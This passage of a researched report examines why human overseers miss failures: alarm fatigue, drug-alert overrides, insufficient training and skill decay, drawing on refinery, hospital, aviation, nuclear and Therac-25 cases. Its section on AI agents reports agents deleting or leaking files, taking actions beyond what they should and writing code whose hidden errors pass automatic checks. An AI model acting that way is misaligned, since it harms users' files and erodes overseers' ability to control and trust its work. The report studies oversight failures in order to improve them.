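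This looks more like overload than a learned habit of ignoring alarms. The console had averaged about five to eight alarms an hour in the first three months of the year and 9.5 the day before the fire, so operators had not spent the year ignoring constant alarms. The most important alarm was also correct. CSB thinks operators might have found the source and closed the valve if there had been fewer alarms, although nobody can be sure. It also blames the refinery for relying on people to prevent overflows that automatic protection should have stopped.

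Monthly averages can hide this danger. The International Society of Automation's alarm standard recommends that a system spend less than 1% of the time in an alarm flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about seven hours a month, and all seven could fall on one operator's shift.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

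Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems against the recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak at most of the electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Only 12 of these, about one in 320, marked a true episode lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines support drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, including three with orders not to resuscitate. Someone who ignored all of these alarms would have been right more than 99% of the time by this standard but would have missed the emergencies in all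 six patients.

Other counts look less bad. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and 15.3% as false. Part of the gap may come from what researchers count. An alarm for low oxygen that recovers within seconds is valid, but the nurse may not need to act on it.

Some of the alarms in San Francisco came from monitor settings that staff could have changed. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of about 130 to 135. The monitor's upper limit was 130, and it averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. The setting that helps a monitor recognise a paced heartbeat was on for only a third of patients with pacemakers. Better training on the monitors might therefore reduce alarm fatigue, if nurses also had time to adjust them.

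Christopher Bonafide and colleagues measured how nurses respond to alarms by filming 38 nurses as they cared for 100 patients in a children's hospital. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reports 11,745 alarms in 551 hours, of which 50 needed action, and a median response time of 10.4 minutes. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm.

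The nurses evidently still heard the alarms, since they answered the most serious kind quickly. But their response time increased by 15% with each hour of the shift. At that rate, a nurse would take about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start. Ordinary tiredness or a build-up of other work may explain the increase.

### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier findings that clinicians override 49% to 96% of such alerts. Many overrides are justified, for example because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, but others have led to serious harm, including deaths.

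Ancker and colleagues examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost no drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

They compared two explanations for alert fatigue. If overload was responsible, clinicians with more work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If repeated exposure dulled the response, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall.

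Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and a further 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of repeated reminders. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Of the six new reminders with enough data, only one had an acceptance rate that peaked early and then declined. It was for flu vaccinations, which patients increasingly got elsewhere as the season went on.

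Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The results on repeats are also ambiguous. A repeat adds to the clinician's load but carries little new information, so a clinician could ignore it because of overload or because it isn't worth attention.

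*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and those who received more alerts may have had harder shifts in other ways.

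### Requests from AI agents

AI coding agents write and run software on a person's computer, and many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such requests in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems. They argue that users become "OK-button machines". They base this on an analogy with web browsers, where people click through most security warnings, but did not measure how people respond to agents.

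Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, also assume that alerts wear people down. They propose a display for submarine crews that would hold back minor cybersecurity alerts when signs such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels suggest the crew is busy. They acknowledge that their central claim, that these signs predict how well a person reviews alerts, is still a hypothesis.

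Evidence about what users do comes from surveys, usage figures, incident reports and experiments. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

| Response to permission requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
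| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers are self-reported, and the true share of users who have become less careful is probably higher. They still suggest that many users ration their attention according to risk, much as the nurses did.

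Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, because if 95% of requests were harmless, someone who read every one carefully would approve about 95%. A better measure is how many harmful requests people approve. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They may have been inattentive or may not have understood the requests.

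*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse. Problems with users' review of the agent's actions were a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not contain enough information for the user to judge it. For instance, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, so even a well-rested user cannot tell from it what code they would be allowing.

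Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases to decision fatigue, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. The reports show that users turned the requests off, but not how they felt or how many requests they had already answered. Some may have judged that the time saved was worth the risk. People rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong, so the 290 reports cannot show how risky the setting is.

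In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that still passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden errors, even though they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the error but misread it. A user who reads every request may still approve bad work.

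Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they had deliberately chosen to check less. One examined the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. That could be complacency or a sensible way to save effort.

### Whether "fatigue" is the right word

Critics of the term can point out that ignoring a mostly false alarm is often reasonable. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, checking it is worthwhile when

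p × cost of missing a fault > cost of checking

When only 1 alarm in 54 is real, checking an alarm is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 54 times as bad as making a check. Checking is clearly worthwhile when the alarm could mean a stopped heart, as long as the nurse has time, but it may not be for a printer warning.

Nurses often do not check an alarm. A nurse looking after two of the San Francisco beds for 12 hours would hear about 187 alarms, and answering them all at two minutes each would take more than six hours. That time would come out of the patients' other care.

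But not every missed alarm can be justified as reasonable discounting. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to alarms at the same rate that alarms are real, which is called probability matching. This is a poor strategy for an overseer who cannot tell alarms apart, because either all of them are worth checking or none are. Someone who checked 1 alarm in 54 at random would find only about 2% of the faults that set off the alarm.

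"Fatigue" is a misleading word for learning to discount an unreliable alarm, because it suggests that rest or more effort would help. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from a record system's alerts because staff did not rely on them. By the behavioural definition, that clinician might still have alarm fatigue. The word does fit part of the problem, since nurses responded to alarms more slowly as their shifts went on. An employer who used "rational behaviour" instead could also overlook staff who discount alarms more than the risk justifies.

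### Telling the explanations apart

Desensitisation, workload and rational discounting can all produce the same missed alarm, but they predict different effects when conditions change.

| Explanation | What should worsen responses | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Long exposure to the same alert, even one that is usually right | A new sound or appearance |
| Workload | More alerts or other tasks at once, even if the alerts are right | More time or staff |
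| Rational discounting | A smaller share of alerts that need action, or costlier checks | A more reliable alert, once people notice the improvement |

Most hospital data cannot separate these explanations because units with more alarms usually also have more false ones. Researchers could separate them in an experiment by independently varying the number of alerts and the share that are real. They could also change an alert's sound without changing its reliability, and test people at the start and end of a shift to measure ordinary tiredness. They would need to plant real faults throughout, because an override rate alone does not show whether people are missing anything important.

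Questionnaires are a poor way to measure alarm fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not score significantly higher for alarm fatigue than those who worked less. The sample was small, and a nurse who works few days a month may have learned years ago which alarms to ignore.

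On current evidence, discounting best explains why nurses answered lethal-rhythm alarms so much faster than other alarms, and workload best explains the Toledo case. The evidence for desensitisation is weaker, because the doctors in Embi and Leonard's trial may have become used to the alert, but they may also have learned that few of the patients it flagged were suitable.

### Fewer alerts, and what they miss

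Removing some alarms adds almost no risk. The San Francisco hospital had changed one heart-rhythm alarm from the manufacturer's silent message to an audible warning, although guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and none of these soundings coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

Refineries can use a deadband, which stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well back into the normal range. If the alarm is set at 80% full with a five-point deadband, a tank hovering around 80% sets off one alarm instead of dozens. At Toledo, the six most frequent alarms made up 47% of the total in the 75 minutes before the fire. The CSB concluded that deadbands and short delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable. The refinery's new owner now reviews alarm floods daily and monthly, according to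 a later CSB summary.

In one San Francisco unit, 91% of the alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart ended within a minute, but doctors look for changes that last at least that long. Delaying each alarm by a minute would have removed most of them, but staff would have learned of every lasting change a minute later.

Temporarily silencing an alarm is riskier. As the Toledo tower filled with naphtha, an operator silenced its two high-level alarms. This removed them from the list of active alarms, and the tower then overflowed.

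Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more faults. If the designer of the 1-in-54 alarm raised its threshold until it sounded falsely on 0.5% of normal checks instead of 5%, signal detection theory predicts that the same sensor would catch 76% of faults instead of 95%. About 1 alarm in 8 would then be real. To deal with as many faults as before, the overseer would have to increase the share of alarms they answer by a quarter. Someone who already answered over 80% of them could not make up the loss even by answering every one.

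Drew and colleagues recommend avoiding this trade-off by having monitors use all the available heart signals. One clear signal is often enough to show that an alarm is false. For the patient who produced 45% of the checked alarms, the chest electrode picked up an adequate signal throughout.

Override rates can fall after a hospital removes alerts even if staff pay no more attention to the ones that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Simpao and colleagues (2014), in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The removal alone could account for that drop. If pharmacists accept 7 alerts out of 100 and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 out of 50, an override rate of 86%.

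*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that ranking alerts by severity, asking for reasons for overrides, and using software that learns which alerts to suppress have each shown promise at single hospitals. Training may also help a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that intensive-care nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

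Zhong and colleagues propose making AI agents' mistakes reversible so that agents can ask for approval less often. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command did so that it can undo errors. Agents corrected hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as before while asking less of the user.

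Nobody can undo a leak, so YoloFS still asks before an agent opens sensitive files. Leaks made up 17% of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues identified what the agent had done. The system also moves much of the user's work to a review at the end, when there may be many changes to read. In another experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way. Users could also miss hidden errors in a final review, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did when finished code looked fine.

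## Not being taught how the machine works and fails

An alert overseer who answers every alarm can still let a failure through if nobody has taught them what the machine does or how it goes wrong. Accident reports often call this "insufficient training", a phrase they use loosely. Here it means that the overseer had never had some knowledge or practice that the task required and that somebody could have provided at the time.

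This definition excludes the loss of skills through disuse, a problem often linked to the crash of Air France 447 in 2009. It also excludes failures that nobody knew about, which no instructor could have covered, and it doesn't determine who was to blame.

Poor training produces a different pattern of mistakes from fatigue. A tired overseer misses only some faults of a given kind, while one who never learned about that kind tends to miss it every time, as do colleagues who took the same course. If two overseers each miss 34% of faults and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss the same fault only about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). But if their course left out one kind of fault, the second overseer adds almost no protection against it.

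### Four gaps in training

| Gap | What the overseer lacks | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and modes | How the system decides what to do, and which settings change its behaviour | Expects an action that the system will not take in its current mode |
| Limits | The conditions in which the system gives wrong results or stops protecting people | Trusts it outside those conditions |
| Practice with failures | Experience of handling a realistic fault | Applies the routine for normal running |
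| Subject knowledge | Understanding of the underlying work, such as reading a scan | Cannot tell a wrong output from a right one |

People who oversee automated systems need different training depending on whether they lack knowledge of the task or of the machine. A radiologist may read scans expertly without knowing that the hospital's software performs badly on images from an older scanner, while a technician may know the software's weaknesses in detail but be unable to read a scan.

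### Mental models and mode confusion

A mental model is the overseer's understanding of what the system is doing, why, and how it can fail. Overseers use it to predict what will happen next and decide where to look, so a wrong model can lead them to take the wrong action and fail to check the reading that would reveal the mistake.

Many of these errors involve modes, which are states in which a system responds to the same input in different ways. A car's cruise control holds a set speed while it is on. If the driver touches the brake, it usually goes into standby and stops controlling the speed. A driver who thinks it is still on has mode confusion, which typically develops like this:

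1. The system changes mode, either on command or as a side effect of another action.
2. An indicator shows the change, but the person misses it or doesn't know what it means.
3. The person keeps predicting the system's behaviour from the old mode.
4. Because the automation seems to be handling the task, the person rarely checks it.
5. The system moves further from what the person expects, until an alarm or a physical sensation reveals the problem.

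The second step can go wrong in two ways. A driver who knows what standby means may overlook a small light, and a clearer light would help. A driver who sees the light but believes that standby still controls the speed needs to learn how the system works.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

Both problems contributed to the crash of a Boeing 777 from Seoul on 6 July 2013. It hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain new to the 777. The pilot monitoring was an experienced 777 captain on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

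*Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, explains how the crew lost automatic control of their speed. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change speed" to descend faster. Less than a minute earlier, he had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. He had apparently forgotten this, according to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), an account of a talk by two of the investigators. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so the autopilot began to climb.

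The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, into "hold" mode, in which it does not control speed. An indication of the new mode appeared for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed it.

The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he overrode it, and that a "wake-up" feature would add power if the aircraft became too slow. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in hold mode.

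At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the correct approach speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing, its engines were idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The crew did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away.

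The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Cox, one of the investigators, writes that all three pilots said soon after the crash that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and maintained the approach speed. Fatigue may help explain why they missed the indicator, but it does not explain this mistaken belief. All three are unlikely to have shared it unless their training allowed it.

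The misunderstanding extended beyond this crew. FlightGlobal reports that an FAA test pilot who flew the Boeing 787, which has a similar autothrottle, told investigators that he did not understand the feature either. The head of training at a large 777 operator did not think the feature was widely known.

Another hidden condition involved the two pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have switched modes and maintained 137 knots. The airline's informal practice was to turn both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on, but the crew followed this loosely, and the two switches were never off together.

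The pilot may, however, have been taught about hold mode. According to Rosenkrans, a ground instructor said he had warned a class including this pilot about the exception, which he called an "anomaly", but the airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. A classroom remark may teach a fact without changing what a pilot expects during a rushed approach. Rosenkrans also cites a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that about 42% of their knowledge of automatic flight systems came from airline flying, and 60% said they had not felt comfortable with the systems until they had flown the line for about three months.

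In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to require better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the aircraft's automation controls speed. Both requests make sense, because when even a test pilot misunderstands a control, its design is probably part of the problem.

### Three Mile Island

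At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators followed a rule from their training in a situation where it was wrong. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

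Emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water. The operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators were conditioned to keep the water at a certain level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. They feared the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no steam to cushion changes in pressure.

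The operators thought the system had too much water because the level in the pressurizer was rising. In normal operation, that level is a reasonable guide to how much water the whole system holds. But the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, and steam was forming elsewhere in the system, so the level could rise while the reactor core was losing water. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The commission concluded that this would not have happened if the operators had left the pumps running, even with the valve stuck open.

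The commission thought the operators' training might have been adequate for normal conditions but paid too little attention to serious accidents. More practice at keeping the water in the pressurizer at its normal level could have made them even quicker to cut the flow. They needed to practise handling a small leak in which the water level rose while the pressure fell.

They also lacked a deep understanding of the physics. The instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but not that the combination meant the water was turning into steam. Someone who understood the physics better might have worked this out, although it would have been difficult because more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

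Other people already knew what the operators needed to know. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose, the pressure fell, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. The incident had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes.

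Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor systems at both plants, warned colleagues that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. An official at the nuclear regulator and an engineer at another electricity company also identified the danger, but their warnings did not reach the operators either.

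The commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed the utility, its suppliers and the regulator for the conditions that led to those actions. Other investigations had called operator error the fundamental cause. The Davis-Besse incident supports the commission's view, because a different crew had already made much the same mistake there.

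### The Therac-25

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, were falsely assured about what it could do to a patient. The machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987 (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). There was never an official investigation. The fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on public documents, including testimony from lawsuits.

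An operator positioned the patient, left the room and typed the prescription at a terminal. If the machine detected a minor problem, it paused, and the operator could press the P key to continue. *The Operator Interface*, a companion to Leveson and Turner's article, explains that some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. An operator involved in one overdose testified that she had learned during her instruction that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

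On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing to treat a man's back with 180 rads of radiation. She typed "x" for X-rays where she needed "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it, and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low.

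The display showed that the patient had received 6 units of the prescribed 202, so the operator pressed P to continue, as she usually did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

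The operator did not know that too much radiation could saturate the machine's dose sensors, and the software did not warn the operator when this happened. A reading of 6 units therefore did not prove that the patient had received a small dose. An instructor could have explained in a few minutes that Malfunction 54 might mean an overdose and that the operator should check on the patient before continuing.

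Knowing what the code meant might not have been enough, because operators seem to have had alarm fatigue as well as poor training. The machine stopped so often for harmless reasons that pressing P had become routine, and one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error, and one reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 reappeared. That patient died three weeks after the treatment.

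The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. They found that it occurred when someone edited the prescription quickly, as a practised operator would. Her training should have explained Malfunction 54, but it could not have taught her to avoid this sequence before anybody had connected it to the overdoses.

The hospital's own experience was also less reassuring than it seemed. It had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. A statistical rule of thumb applies when a series of independent cases contains no failures:

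highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of cases

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range. For 500 patients it is 0.6%, or about one patient in 167. The hospital's record was therefore consistent with a fatal overdose rate that nobody would accept.

AECL's assurances also affected how hospitals interpreted injuries. It had told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that modifications had improved safety by at least "five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. When a patient there developed a striped burn, staff looked for causes outside the machine and X-rayed her heating pad. They did not suspect the Therac-25 until a second patient received an overdose about a year later.

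The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault did not injure patients in this way even when operators knew nothing about it. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, new students who edited prescriptions in unusual ways only blew fuses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are harder to classify. The plane's larger engines could make it unstable in rare situations, so Boeing added software, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

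Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. This counts as insufficient training because the pilots needed the information and Boeing could have provided it. The dispute is over whether it was a failing of the pilots, the manufacturer or the regulator.

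Albright (2019), in *Case Study Lion Air 610*, argues from a pilot's point of view that blaming the aircraft may hide the need for better pilot training. The aircraft's previous flight gives this argument some support. According to the NTSB, that crew kept countering automatic nose-down movements until the captain cut off the automatic control with two switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut it off again. This shows that a crew could stop the movements without having been given a description of MCAS, but we can't tell from one success what share of crews would have managed it.

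Boeing's safety assessment depended on pilots responding well. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Albright writes that Boeing relied on MCAS in part to avoid requiring more pilot training. The US House Transportation Committee also investigated, and its *Final Committee Report* includes a section titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS".

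The FAA allowed manufacturers to make this kind of assumption. The NTSB found that the FAA's guidance did not clearly explain how to account for several alerts going off at once. On the Ethiopian flight, the stall warning began shaking the control column just after take-off and continued while the nose repeatedly pitched down. A crew in that situation has to work out which warnings are false before it can choose the right procedure. Testing one fault at a time would not show how long that takes.

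"Insufficient training" accurately describes what the pilots knew, but Boeing bears most of the responsibility for it, because pilots cannot study a function that is missing from their manual. The FAA shares responsibility because its guidance let an important assumption about pilots go without a realistic test. Albright's concern is still reasonable, since better general training might have saved one or both flights.

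But training would not have fixed the reliance on one sensor. If 19 out of 20 trained crews could recover from the malfunction, one malfunction in 20 would still end in a crash. A written warning is also not the same as training. The FAA issued emergency instructions to 737 MAX operators after the first crash. Yet SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the second investigation, states that recovery was not possible without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

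### What overseers of AI need to know

The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft, and its pilots did not learn about an important change. People who oversee AI systems can face this problem every few months, because developers often replace or adjust the model behind a product. After an update, what an overseer learned about the system in training may no longer be accurate.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. One is "epistemic access", which means knowing enough to recognise and reduce a system's risks. The others are the power to intervene, self-control and suitable motives. An untrained overseer lacks epistemic access, and a fatigued one fails the self-control condition.

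For the same study, researchers asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' work in their own fields. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find wrongly awarded points. They also wanted to know more about its capabilities and how it reached its decisions.

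These people knew the subject well enough to grade the answers themselves, but they still wanted to know the system's limits to decide where to look. The workshops recorded their requests but did not test whether this information would help them catch more errors. With so little time, even well-informed experts might have missed many errors.

Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers increasingly need to understand how AI models behave and what kinds of errors they make. Some of these errors can't be seen in a single case. A radiologist can correct one AI-written report without noticing that the software has become slightly less accurate over six months (model drift). A safety officer who follows results across many patients is more likely to notice. So no one person needs to know everything, but the radiologist has to know what to report and to whom.

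For each of the four gaps, some of what overseers need is already available, and some is unknown even to the developers.

| Gap | What an employer can teach now | What nobody can fully teach yet |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and modes | What data, tools and permissions the system has, and what has changed since the last version | Exactly why a model produced a particular output |
| Limits | Test results for the current version on different kinds of cases | A complete list of its failures, or how the next version will behave |
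| Practice with failures | Exercises with known errors, including ones that look convincing | Failures that nobody has seen, such as new ones that arise when several AI agents interact |
| Subject knowledge | How to do or check the underlying work | How to check work that no available expert can evaluate |

Explanations from an AI system don't replace training in how it works and fails. Gaube and colleagues note that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. An explanation can also seem more informative than it is, like the light at Three Mile Island that seemed to show the valve's position.

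Testing can reduce uncertainty about how often a system fails but cannot eliminate it. Suppose a company tests an AI system on 1,000 typical cases and never sees it invent a patient's allergy. By the rule of thumb used for the Therac-25, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or up to 300 invented allergies a month if the system handles 100,000 cases a month. After an update, the earlier tests still provide some evidence about the new version, but nobody can be sure how much without testing it again. The new cases may also differ from the tested ones, and then the rule no longer applies.

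If an overseer misses a failure that nobody could have described beforehand, insufficient training is not the cause, and more training may achieve little. Restricting what the system can do is often better. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of interacting AI agents, which might need developers to set guardrails before deployment.

Experts can, however, catch errors that nobody has listed. A radiologist who reads the scan independently may notice that a report is wrong without knowing how the software failed. Subject knowledge also remains useful when the model changes, so it is probably the safest long-term investment for an employer. But an independent check can take nearly as long as doing the work without AI. Gaube and colleagues also warn that relying on AI can erode this expertise, so it needs to be maintained.

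## Skills lost because the machine does the work

An overseer who learned a task well can still lose the ability to do it after a machine takes over. This skill decay is one of the problems Bainbridge warned about.

A failed takeover from an automated system can look the same whether the overseer's skill had decayed, they had never learned the task, or their attention had lapsed after a long watch. Someone whose skill has decayed once passed a test of it but would now fail even when rested, and they usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. Someone who never learned the task would not have passed before, while someone whose attention lapsed would still pass when rested. Investigators need a record of what the person could do before to tell these cases apart, and they seldom have one.

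### Which skills fade fastest

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

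A likely reason is that the instruments keep showing a pilot whose hand-flying is rusty how far the aircraft has strayed, so the pilot can correct it. But often nothing in the cockpit shows that a pilot has forgotten a step or is wrong about where the aircraft is. US rules reflect this difference by letting pilots fly in clear weather without passengers after almost two years without flying, but barring them from flying on instruments after six months.

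Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots fly hundreds of hours a year with the automation on and could in principle keep their thinking skills by following each step the flight computer takes.

### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, 623 of them in the past year. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised it even sometimes. None practised navigating by radio beacon alone, the older method that the flight computer has largely replaced.

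Over about five hours, each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings at an airport most of them had never used. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| **By hand, from the basic instruments, on arrival** | |
| Holding the assigned course | 1 of 48 |
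| Holding the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Holding the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| **Navigating without the flight computer** | |
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

With the autopilot on, the pilots made no course errors, one altitude error and four speed errors on the same arrival assignments. The differences from hand flying could be due to chance. Their hand flying was less reliable during abandoned landings, when a lot happens at once. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

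The pilots had more trouble with navigation. Nearly all of them tuned the beacon correctly, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of the flight. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud but did not descend to it. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a navigation error.

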